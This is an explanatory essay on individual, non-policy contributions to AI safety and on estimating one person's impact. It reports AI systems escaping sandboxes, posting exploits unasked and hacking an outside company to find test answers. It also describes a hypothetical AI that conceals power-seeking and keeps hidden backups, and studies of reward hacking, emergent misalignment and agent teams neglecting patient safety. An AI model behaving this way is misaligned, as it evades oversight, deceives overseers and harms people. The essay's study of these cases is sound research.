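# What individuals can do, besides policy advocacy, to make AI development safer and keep control of it from concentrating

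## Two dangers from advanced AI and what one person can do about them

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing severe harm as it grows more capable. Much of it centres on frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their newest systems work as agents. Given a task, an agent makes a plan, writes and runs code, searches the web and adjusts when it meets an obstacle. The companies want to build systems that outperform people at most mental work.

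That ambition carries two dangers. People may lose control of the systems, or a few people may use them to gain control of everything. Governments can act on both with laws and treaties, and many people spend their careers pressing them to do so. One person can also help without trying to change a law, by doing research or engineering, working inside the companies, training newcomers, running organisations or giving money.

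### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims that people did not intend and can no longer correct. Unintended behaviour alone does not qualify, because people routinely fix software that misbehaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, limits the term to cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a similar definition and distinguishes several ways control could be lost: AI systems might actively defeat their safeguards, people might passively cede control, or somebody might deliberately release a highly autonomous system.

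*Loss of control*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes two small escapes by AI models that have already happened. In the first, testers told Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model still in development, to get out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and email a safety researcher, Sam Bowman. It did, and then posted details of the exploit on public websites without being asked. A few months later, OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke out of their sandbox without being told to and hacked an outside company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

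In both cases people could still step in afterwards. The profile also describes a scenario in which they couldn't. A company builds a system about as able as a human worker and runs hundreds of millions of copies of it. The original had concealed a drive for power, which every copy shares. The copies earn money, do research and improve robots, and the economy comes to depend on them. By the time people see the problem, switching the copies off could collapse the economy, and the copies may have hidden backups and computers of their own.

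Experts disagree widely about how likely these dangers are. In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith asked reviewers of his report on power-seeking AI for the probability that such AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and their answers ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, while "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, put it at 0.38%. The two exercises asked different questions and both predate today's agents, so they are better evidence of disagreement than of the size of the risk.

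The direct evidence is thin too. 80,000 Hours, which ranks loss of control among the world's most pressing problems, concedes that it has seen no substantial evidence of AI systems systematically trying to undermine human control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios, though it treats this as a reason to keep monitoring the abilities that would make them possible. Those who worry reply that a system good at hiding its aims would leave little evidence until late. That may be true, but a sceptic can fairly complain that it makes the worry hard to refute by observation. Their other reply, which seems stronger, is that nobody could undo the outcome, so even a 1% chance would justify a good deal of work in advance.

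### Concentration of control

Concentration of control means that a few people direct advanced AI, and through it most important decisions, without effective checks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can shift power between people even when it "behaves as its operators intend", so control can become concentrated without any malfunction.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, defines this danger more loosely, as any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. Three enormously rich AI companies would fit that definition, but they would fit the stricter one only if courts, voters, rivals and their own staff could no longer stop them.

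Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, sets out the argument most fully in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, first published in 2025. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone with plans on that scale has had to convince many people that the plans were at least acceptable. Hadshar argues that a workforce of AI systems would remove that need, especially for whoever had the best systems.

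Hadshar describes three routes to extreme concentration of power. The most abrupt is an AI-enabled power grab, in which a small group seizes an institution such as a government by using AI to do what once needed many willing people. Economic forces could lead to similar concentration without a seizure, by making the owners of AI so rich that they can sway or bypass governments. A government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would also lose a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and content, since it would no longer depend on their work. The third route, which Hadshar calls epistemic interference, is the erosion of people's ability to see what is happening and respond together. It could result from secrecy, the speed of events, mass persuasion, or AI advisers biased towards the companies that built them. Hadshar considers this route the least studied. Each route would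 make the others easier, and the experts Hadshar consulted disagree about which matters most.

In the profile's invented example, a company called Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, merges all American AI development under one council, where Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the AI advisers. In 2032 the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its main rival. The council's economic models, which run on Apex technology, forecast collapse if the merger is blocked. Citizens ask their AI assistants, most of which come from one of the two merging companies, and get persuasive arguments for the merger. The president's proposal fails. Elections could continue throughout. An interview with Hadshar for 80,000 Hours describes an America where the candidate who promises the best material benefits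 wins, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

This may not happen. AI may improve too slowly for anyone to build a commanding lead, competition may put equally good systems in many hands, or existing institutions may redistribute the gains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that concentration alone is not a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual corrections fail. Hadshar's answer to the second part is that strikes and uprisings work because rulers need people's labour and soldiers' obedience, and full automation would end both needs. This is convincing for an economy that runs almost entirely on AI, but much weaker for one that is half automated, where a strike would still do damage.

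### Where the remedies meet and where they part

Tom Davidson, who also works at Forethought, has observed that the two dangers unfold in nearly the same way. In one, people develop superhuman AI that is misaligned (it pursues aims its makers did not intend), and it seizes power for itself. In the other, a small group controls the superhuman AI, and the AI seizes power for the group. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that shares its title with Hadshar's profile, quotes this comparison.

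A remedy that targets what the two dangers have in common therefore helps against both. The clearest example is the alignment audit, an examination of an AI model for aims or loyalties that its developer did not intend or did not disclose. A capable auditor has a chance of finding a hidden aim whether it arose by accident in training or an executive put it there. Computer security at the AI companies also helps against both. It hinders insiders who want to tamper with a model, and Benjamin Todd notes in *What would actually reduce AI risk* (2026) that weak security would make it easy for AI agents to escape. Security also concentrates power somewhat by slowing the spread of AI abilities, but Hadshar, in a profile for 80,000 Hours, expects it to reduce concentration on balance.

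The remedies for the two dangers conflict over how many developers there should be. Companies in a race have a reason to skimp on safety, while a single developer would face no race but would answer to nobody. Hadshar and Davidson examine one form of this choice in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what human minds can. Merging the Western projects would end the race among them. The effect on the race with China is unclear, since the United States might speed up or slow down and China might speed up in response. Power would certainly become more concentrated, because the merged project would have no Western rival and closer ties to the US government, and the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralising would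 be bad for that reason, and that it would be more useful to work on improving whichever arrangement comes about.

The opposite extreme, publishing every model for anyone to download, doesn't solve the problem either. Todd objects that it would eventually give everyone the ability to make advanced bioweapons.

A less obvious conflict concerns obedience. Research that makes AI systems reliably do what their operators want reduces the risk of losing control of AI. It may also remove a deterrent, because a would-be dictator who suspects that the AI could turn on its operator has a reason to hold back. Limiting what a system will do for anyone, for example by training it to follow the law, would ease the conflict, but someone has to choose and build those limits. A person who works only on preventing loss of control can therefore increase the risk of concentrated power without noticing. Hadshar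 recommends that most people keep concentration of power in mind while they work on something else, partly because badly executed plans to prevent it could backfire.

### What counts as policy advocacy

Policy advocacy means trying to change laws or government decisions, including by lobbying, campaigning and drafting bills for legislators. The other contributions work through researchers, company staff, donors and the builders of AI models. The distinction depends on whose decision a person is trying to change, not on the person's employer or the subject of the work.

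Suppose an engineer builds a tool that detects hidden loyalties in AI models. Several developers start using it, and two years later a regulator makes it compulsory. Building the tool was not advocacy, because the tool was already useful and would have stayed useful without the requirement. If the engineer had also spent a year persuading the regulator to require it, that work would have been advocacy.

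Employees of an AI company who petition a government are engaged in policy advocacy, because they are asking for a government decision. This is true even though their jobs give the petition its weight and they may take a personal risk in signing. If they made the same demand of their own management, it would not be policy advocacy.

The boundary between policy advocacy and other work is blurry in places. The 80,000 Hours profile of power concentration lists its technical remedies both as work for engineers and as policies that someone might advocate. Journalism about AI companies may influence a company, a legislature or both. The boundary also isn't a ranking by importance. *Extreme power concentration*, the LessWrong post, is an appeal to technical people, but its author suspects that policy will make the biggest difference.

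The 80,000 Hours profile on loss of control lists fourteen ways to contribute, from hardware expertise to work as an executive assistant. Most of those outside policy fit into a few broad kinds, and the table also includes dissent by employees.

| Kind of contribution | What the person does | Through whom it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Studies how to test, understand, align or contain AI models | Developers who adopt the methods |
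| Engineering and security | Builds testing tools, monitoring systems and defences against theft or tampering | Developers and outside evaluators who run them |
| A job inside a frontier AI company | Works on safety or security, or influences how the company builds and releases models | Colleagues and managers |
| Dissent by employees | Refuses work, discloses dangers, resigns or acts jointly with colleagues | Company leaders, the press and the public |
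| Field-building | Finds, trains, connects and supports people who work on AI safety | The people who go on to do the work |
| Founding and running organisations | Starts or manages a research group, evaluator or training programme | Its staff and the users of its work |
| Giving money | Donates, or selects grants for a funder | The recipients |

### How many people do this work

Few people work on AI safety, though the number is rising quickly. AI safety organisations had about 400 full-time-equivalent staff in 2022 and about 1,100 by 2025. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 did technical research and 500 did non-technical work. The non-technical staff included people in governance and advocacy, so fewer than 1,100 worked outside policy.

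The 2025 figure comes from staff estimates for a list of 70 technical and 45 non-technical organisations. It leaves out people whose employers are not labelled "AI safety", such as a university researcher who spends half the week on it, and few Chinese groups are on the list. It also overcounts, because not everyone at a listed organisation works on safety. 80,000 Hours thinks the omissions matter more and puts the number of people working on major AI risks at a few thousand. Todd also puts it in the thousands, compared with more than 100,000 people working to speed AI up.

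A newer measure, based on research papers, supports the complaint that lists of safety organisations miss people. Safety papers made up 0.3% of the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019, and 8.3% at the two of those conferences with results for 2026. Only about 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026 had an identifiable tie to a known safety organisation or funder, so most of the authors probably work outside the organisations on any such list. These figures depend on a language model that sorted papers by title and abstract, and the line between safety and ordinary reliability research is unclear.

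Only a very small share of this effort goes to preventing concentration of control. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours reports a few dozen people known to be working on it, not all of them full-time, and one known public round of grants as of September 2025, worth $4 million. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* estimated that perhaps a dozen people were working on it full-time in 2026. This suggests that one more capable person could matter a great deal. But there are few jobs in the area, and Hadshar does not yet see a project worth directing large numbers of people towards.

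## How to estimate the difference one person makes

A person choosing between two jobs, or between a job and a donation, needs at least a rough estimate of how much difference each would make. Knowing that few people work in a field isn't enough to tell how much one more would add. Many of the methods for estimating this come from economics and from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time or money.

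### Expected, marginal and counterfactual impact

Suppose an independent evaluator, an organisation outside the AI companies that tests their models, employs ten engineers who together find 50 serious flaws a year. An eleventh would probably add fewer than the average of five, because the first ten are likely to have found the easy flaws already. Say the eleventh has a 10% chance of inventing a technique that exposes 11 more flaws, and will otherwise find just one. The expected gain from hiring the eleventh is then two flaws (0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1).

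Expected impact weights each possible result by its probability. Here it is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2 flaws a year.

Marginal impact is what one more unit of something adds while everything else stays the same. If ten engineers find an average of five flaws each, and adding an eleventh is expected to raise the total by two, the eleventh engineer's marginal impact is two flaws, well below the average.

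Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise, including how other people would have reacted. If the candidate declines, the evaluator will hire someone else, who would find an expected 1.5 flaws a year. The candidate's counterfactual impact at the evaluator is then 0.5 flaws a year, a tenth of the average. It would be negative if the other person would find more flaws than the candidate.

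### How the value of one more person falls as a field grows

To compare whole problems, 80,000 Hours looks for those that are large in scale, solvable and neglected. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that the choice of problem could multiply a person's impact by more than 100. In the quantitative version of the framework, three factors multiply to give the good that one extra person does:

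- scale: the good done by solving 1% of the problem
- solvability: the percentage of the problem that 1% more effort would solve
- neglectedness: the percentage that one extra person adds to the effort

80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that tens of people work on each of many other risks. One person adds 0.1% to a field of 1,000 and 5% to a field of 20. If the two problems were equally large and equally solvable, the person would do 50 times as much good in the smaller field.

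That comparison assumes that solvability stays constant as a field grows, in other words, that returns are logarithmic. If N people produce a benefit of k log N, where k is a constant that combines scale and solvability, one more person adds about k/N. On this assumption, the growth of AI safety organisations from about 400 staff to about 1,100 cut the value of the next person by a factor of 2.75. Strictly, the formula applies to total work done so far, not current headcount, but the two rise together in a field that grows at a steady percentage rate.

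Owen Cotton-Barratt, in essays for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains why returns might follow this curve. In a field with thirty equally valuable problems, ten might take about 1 person-year each, another ten 10 each and the last ten 100 each. People who start with the easiest will solve the first ten in 10 person-years, the next ten in another 100 and the last ten in another 1,000. Each roughly tenfold increase in total effort therefore produces the same gain.

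Real researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy. In one of Cotton-Barratt's models, they work on 100 problems in parallel, and doubling the total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 divides the value of the next unit by 1.4. If returns were logarithmic, it would be divided by 2. The logarithmic approximation is rough, but it has some support from economics. According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of research productivity across several industries, doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

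The curve fits least well at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. If AI safety is still new and its benefit grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, growth from 400 to 1,100 people reduced the value of adding one more by a factor of only about 1.7.

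Logarithmic returns fail where work needs a critical mass. For example, an auditing team may need five people with different skills before it can examine a single model, so the first four achieve almost nothing until the fifth joins. In such a field, neglect is a reason to stay away unless the newcomer can bring others along. Work on concentration of control, which has at most a few dozen people, could plausibly be such a field.

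Even where returns diminish, a neglected field isn't always the better choice, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* argues. Neglectedness depends only on N in the formula, so a person still has to estimate k. A field with k = 1,000 and 1,000 people gains 1 unit from the next person, while a field with k = 10 and 20 people gains half a unit.

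### Replaceability

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work about as well. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2014) imagines a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity. If she declined the job, the charity would hire someone who would save nine, so her taking it saves only one more life a week. MacAskill concludes that people like her would usually do more good by earning a high salary and donating much of it, because whoever took the high-paying job in their place would probably donate very little.

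80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, spread this argument in its early years. In 2015 it published *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, which includes an apology to people whom the argument may have put off useful jobs. Some readers had also used the argument to excuse taking harmful jobs, on the grounds that someone else would do the harm anyway. The argument shows only that a person's impact is smaller than it looks, and half of a large benefit or harm is still large. 80,000 Hours says the reduction may be modest, because the employer may find nobody else, the next candidate may be much worse, and a displaced candidate can do good elsewhere.

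All three fit into one calculation. Suppose a safety post produces 100 units of value a year with the best candidate in it and 80 with the runner-up. If the best candidate declines, there is a 30% chance that the post stays empty. The gain from accepting is

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44.

In the 70% of cases where the runner-up would have taken the post, the runner-up is free to do other work when the best candidate accepts. If the runner-up then has an even chance of getting another post worth 60, this adds 0.7 × 0.5 × 60 = 21. The best candidate also gives up a job that would have produced 10. The total is 44 + 21 − 10 = 55, a little over half of what the candidate appears to achieve.

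The table shows how the total responds when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Input | In the example | Less favourable value | Total | More favourable value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the post would otherwise stay empty | 30% | 10% | 45 | 60% | 70 |
| Runner-up's output in the post | 80 | 95 | 44.5 | 50 | 76 |
| Runner-up's chance of another post | 50% | 0% | 34 | 100% | 76 |
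| Value the runner-up adds there | 60 | 10 | 37.5 | 80 | 62 |
| Value of the candidate's next-best job | 10 | 60 | 5 | 0 | 65 |

Over these ranges, the value of the candidate's next-best job matters most. Each unit of it reduces the total by one, while each unit of the runner-up's output reduces the total by only 0.7. The figure of 10 for the next-best job is probably too low for many strong candidates, since someone who can get one safety job can often get another. If the next-best job is worth 65 or more, accepting the post gains nothing.

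The figure of 60 units for the runner-up's other post is also suspect, because it is right only if that post would otherwise have stayed empty. If somebody else would have done 50 units of work there, the runner-up adds only 10, and the person the runner-up displaces has to find another job in turn. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Benjamin Todd, 2012) calls this chain of replacements the "Iteration Effect" and criticises the comparison with a single replacement for ignoring it.

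A chain of replacements can also lead out of the field. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a person who takes a contested job may mostly advance the runner-up's priorities. If the runner-up for an AI safety job would otherwise work on malaria, part of what the best candidate achieves by accepting is the runner-up's work on malaria. Someone who cares only about AI should give that part almost no value.

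Few people can fill in these numbers with confidence, but an employer can often answer the most useful question: what would it do if the candidate declined? Employers tend to report a large gap between their first and second choices. A 2024 survey asked people at organisations in the effective altruism movement how much money would make them indifferent between the two for a typical post. The median was $50,000 for a junior post and $225,000 for a senior one, and the means were roughly twice as high. These are hypothetical valuations by people who had already ranked the candidates. If a second round of interviews would have produced a different winner, the real gap is smaller than they think.

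### Why averages mislead

In some kinds of work, results are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people or organisations account for most of them. Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 0.5% hold more than two thirds of the total market value, according to Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?*. The other 99.5% are therefore worth, on average, no more than about a third of the overall average, so a founder who expects an average result will probably be disappointed, even if the average is correct.

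The same is true of safety work if a few discoveries or organisations produce most of the benefit. A project with a 1% chance of producing 1,000 units of benefit, and otherwise none, has an expected impact of 10 units, but nearly everyone who tries such a project will achieve nothing. Someone who evaluated 20 of them would probably find no successes and conclude that they were worthless. If one of the 20 did succeed, the average would be 50 units, and the projects would look five times as good as they are.

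Heavy tails also change the hiring calculation. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) explains that the gap between the best applicant and the runner-up depends on how ability is distributed among applicants. If ability follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of ten applicants beats the second by about eight points on average, and the best of 100 by only about five. If it follows a power law in which the number of people above a given level falls by a factor of four each time the level doubles, the best applicant's expected ability is twice the runner-up's, whether ten people apply or 10,000. A large applicant pool is therefore a good reason not to apply if ability follows the bell curve, but a poor one if it follows the power law.

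It is hard to know which case applies to a given job. Published estimates of the top 1%'s share of output range from about 3% to 80%, depending on the occupation and the measure. Past results also reflect luck and early advantages as well as ability. *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) examines fighter pilots' victories, scientists' grants and Olympic medals. It notes that heavy-tailed success is common in competition but can reflect either runaway dominance or a fair chance for skill to build up.

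Differences in productivity between people matter for a career decision only to the extent that someone could have predicted them. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) argues that the differences can be very important but that people often oversell them. In the hiring example, this is a reason to try 50 as well as 80 for the runner-up, and not to assume that the best candidate is a star.

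### Shared credit

When several people contribute to one result, their counterfactual impacts may not add up to its value. If an engineer builds an audit tool and a colleague gets access to the model it will examine, and neither is any use without the other, each person's counterfactual impact is the full value of the audit. For an audit worth 100 units, their impacts add up to 200. The sum can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so the world would still have had it if one of them hadn't, and the counterfactual impact of each was roughly zero.

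Nuño Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that such cases can lead to bad decisions. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If each expects the other to fund P, each concludes that contributing to P would add 15 units, while funding Q or R would add only 10. Both therefore choose P and produce 15 units, when funding Q and R would have produced 20.

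Sempere's remedy is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. A person's Shapley value is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time. If Alice and Bob fund P, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 15, so each gets 7.5. That is less than the 10 each would get from a separate project, so Alice and Bob would choose Q and R if they went by Shapley values. Shapley values always sum to the total benefit, and people who contribute equally get equal shares.

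The method also changes how credit for a job is divided. If a post is worth 100 units and three equally good applicants have nothing else to do, the counterfactual impact of any one applicant is zero, because another could step in. The Shapley value of each applicant is 8.3, and the organisation that created the post gets the other 75. Sempere applies the method to harm by imagining ten people who each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, where the first release alone does all the harm. Each could offer the excuse, truthfully, that the harm would have happened anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of it.

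Critics reply that counterfactuals are enough for making a decision, because the aim is to choose the option that leaves the world better off. Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Alice's money now produces 15 units at P or 10 at Q. A simple use of Shapley values credits her with 7.5 at P and 10 at Q, which would lead her to choose Q, the worse option. The philosopher Derek Parfit had earlier raised the same kind of objection to judging acts by a person's share of a joint benefit.

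Defenders of the Shapley value answer that once Bob has paid, he is no longer a participant but part of Alice's circumstances. Alice is then the only person left to decide, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact and the objection no longer applies. Neither method is reliable in the harder cases, where nobody has committed yet.

Suppose three research groups could each try to build a detector for secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions of an AI system to serve one person or group. A working detector is worth 100 units, each attempt costs 20, and each has an independent 50% chance of success. If a group expects the other two to try, joining them would raise the chance of success from 75% to 87.5%. That gain is worth 12.5 units, less than the cost of 20, so the group drops out. If all three reason this way, nobody tries. If they use Shapley values instead, each group is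 credited with about 29 units, more than the cost, so all three go ahead, for a net benefit of 27.5. By talking to each other, they would find the best plan, which is for two groups to try, for a net benefit of 35.

The critics of Shapley values seem to be right that counterfactual estimates are better for making decisions, provided that they include a realistic forecast of how others will respond. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, when a funder wants to judge track records without counting the same success several times.

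### Estimating an outcome that nobody can observe

All these calculations need a measure of value, and medical researchers can use healthy life expectancy. Cotton-Barratt supposes that investment in medical research grows by 3% a year and that the research adds six months to healthy life expectancy every decade. Each 3% increase in investment then adds about 0.6 months, so k in the logarithmic formula is about 20 months.

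AI safety has no equivalent series, because success means that a catastrophe doesn't happen. Suppose a research programme cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 10% to 9.9%. To have a good chance of detecting that difference statistically, people would need to observe about 1.4 million runs of history with the programme and as many without it, but they can observe only one. If no catastrophe follows, the programme may have prevented one, but there was a 90% chance of avoiding it even without the programme.

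Estimates of one person's impact rely on proxies, such as the number of papers published, flaws found, people trained, or developers who adopt a method. A good proxy needs few assumptions to link it to the outcome. A developer's use of a new test before releasing a model is better evidence of impact than 100 citations, though the test might still miss the failure that matters. Estimates also depend on when dangerous systems arrive, because a method that comes later cannot help with them.

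Proxies work best for comparing similar options. An evaluator choosing between two engineers for the same post can compare how many flaws each would find without knowing how much a flaw matters. But someone choosing between a security job and a donation to a training programme needs to know how much each reduces the risk. If it takes three guesses to get from the proxy to the outcome, and each could be off by a factor of three, the final estimate could be off by a factor of 27 in either direction.

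## Safety research and how it reaches AI developers

Most safety researchers don't control the models they hope to improve, so even excellent research may have no effect if the developers who do control them don't act on it.

### What counts as safety research

Safety research is work meant to keep AI systems from causing severe harm, including studying how they might cause it. Capabilities work mainly makes them more powerful, and ordinary product quality work makes them more useful to customers.

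Suppose a coding assistant sometimes writes code that passes the user's tests but doesn't do the job, a form of cheating that researchers call reward hacking. An engineer who reduces the cheating because customers complain is doing product quality work. One who trains the assistant to solve harder problems is doing capabilities work. A researcher who studies whether a model that learns to cheat also learns to deceive its supervisors is doing safety research.

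A project can fall into more than one of these categories, and some safety research also speeds up progress in capabilities. The distinction still matters for estimating how much one more person would add. Companies have a commercial reason to fix faults that their customers notice. They have less reason to check whether a model behaves well only until it gets an opportunity to misbehave, so one more person working on that probably adds more.

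80,000 Hours describes technical safety research as ranging from experiments on current models to mathematical work on the properties future systems would need. There are fewer jobs in theoretical work.

### From a finding to a safer model

A study usually lowers risk in four steps: it produces a finding, the finding becomes a method that engineers can use, a developer adopts the method, and the method affects deployed models.

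Any of these steps can fail. The finding may be wrong, or true only of the model in the experiment. A correct finding may not lead to a method developers can use. Developers may ignore a method that costs too much or makes their models less useful, which is why 80,000 Hours says that a practical solution has to keep systems economically competitive and continue to work as they improve. A method that developers adopt may also fail on real models, or hide the problem from tests without removing it.

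Suppose a finding has a 70% chance of being right, a 30% chance of leading to a usable method if it is right, a 40% chance of that method being adopted, and a 50% chance of the method working once adopted. The chance that the finding makes deployed models safer is then 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 4%. An engineer who raises the chance of adoption to 80% by making the method easier to use doubles that overall chance without new research. Todd thinks engineering and operations are rapidly becoming the bottleneck in this field, and lists getting tests implemented among the useful projects.

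### Emergent misalignment

One finding has passed through most of this chain. In 2025 Jan Betley and a small group of colleagues outside the large AI companies fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it.

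The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training examples, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Betley's group named this emergent misalignment. When they trained models on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes, they found no such effect. This suggests that the cause was what the bad code implied about the character of an assistant that would slip it to an unsuspecting user, rather than the code itself.

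The result has held up fairly well. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated it on GPT-4o, where misalignment rose on all six benchmarks, including by 23.1 percentage points for deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA (a test of truthful answers) and 13.4 on a general alignment benchmark. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two from the Chinese Qwen series. However, an earlier study found no effect in a smaller Qwen model.

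Within months, OpenAI researchers reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), then produced it with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A GPT-4o model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested that someone who needed money rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores rather than examples, to reward a different model for wrong answers.

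To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which match a recognisable concept. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the bad training and picked the 1,000 that looked most promising. By turning these up and down, they found ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most powerful corresponded to a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the damaged models behave better. After further fine-tuning on only 200 harmless examples, the model trained on insecure code no longer showed any misalignment on their tests.

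*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for preventing the problem. If the training data rewards cheating, the developer rewrites the training prompts to ask for it openly, for example by requesting code that works only on the test cases provided. A model that cheats on request is following instructions, so the training is less likely to make it cheat in general. In four settings, models trained this way learned less of the unwanted behaviour, with little loss of the wanted skills.

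According to Dubiński and colleagues, who cite a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues, Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the production training of its models, in a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The same paper found that a misaligned model could still misbehave in some contexts after further training to make it behave well.

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies for misbehaviour that models learn from bad training examples: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three worked on the standard questions, but the misbehaviour returned when the researchers altered the questions to resemble the training data. The table shows the results for GPT-4o trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations.

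| Share of insecure code in the training data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt asks for a Python string |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

Even 10,000 harmless examples after the bad training left some misbehaviour on prompts that resembled code, so the 200-example repair may have fixed less than it seemed to. With inoculation prompting, the inoculating instruction became a trigger for misbehaviour, as did similar instructions with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller in training that more closely resembled Anthropic's, but did not disappear. Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments are small and artificial, and think the remedies may be worthwhile for developers who know the remedies' limits.

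The replications, OpenAI's follow-up and Anthropic's adoption of inoculation prompting are all documented, but it is an inference that Betley's group caused the adoption. Inoculation prompting closely resembles the group's experiment with educational requests, but a company worried about reward hacking might have thought of it anyway. If Anthropic would have done so six months later, the group's work brought the protection forward by six months. It is also an inference that Anthropic's deployed models are safer as a result, because that depends on how they would have behaved without the change and how much misbehaviour the standard tests miss.

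The case shows that a small outside group can set the research agenda of much larger companies. It probably helped that the experiment was easy to repeat and that the eventual fix required little more than a change of wording.

### A safety lead for a team of AI agents

People can use some safety research without waiting for a developer to retrain a model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines why several AI agents working together can behave less safely than one agent running on the same model, and anyone who runs such a team can use its result.

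In the main experiment, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They couldn't meet both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would have brought the average to $1,445. The researchers gave the job either to one agent or to a project manager with eight coders, and typically repeated each arrangement about 30 times per model.

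With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. How a model behaves alone or in one kind of team is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in another kind of team.

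Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder on a team kept to its own module, so teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Once the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the gap fell to about four points and was no longer statistically significant. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the recommender task.

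Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat in a few cases. In the most reliable remedy, the project manager wrote a document specifying the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work. The manager then made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished product and authorized to change any file. Together these steps raised the sepsis score by 32 points over the ordinary team, compared with 26 for the safety lead alone and 15 for the document alone.

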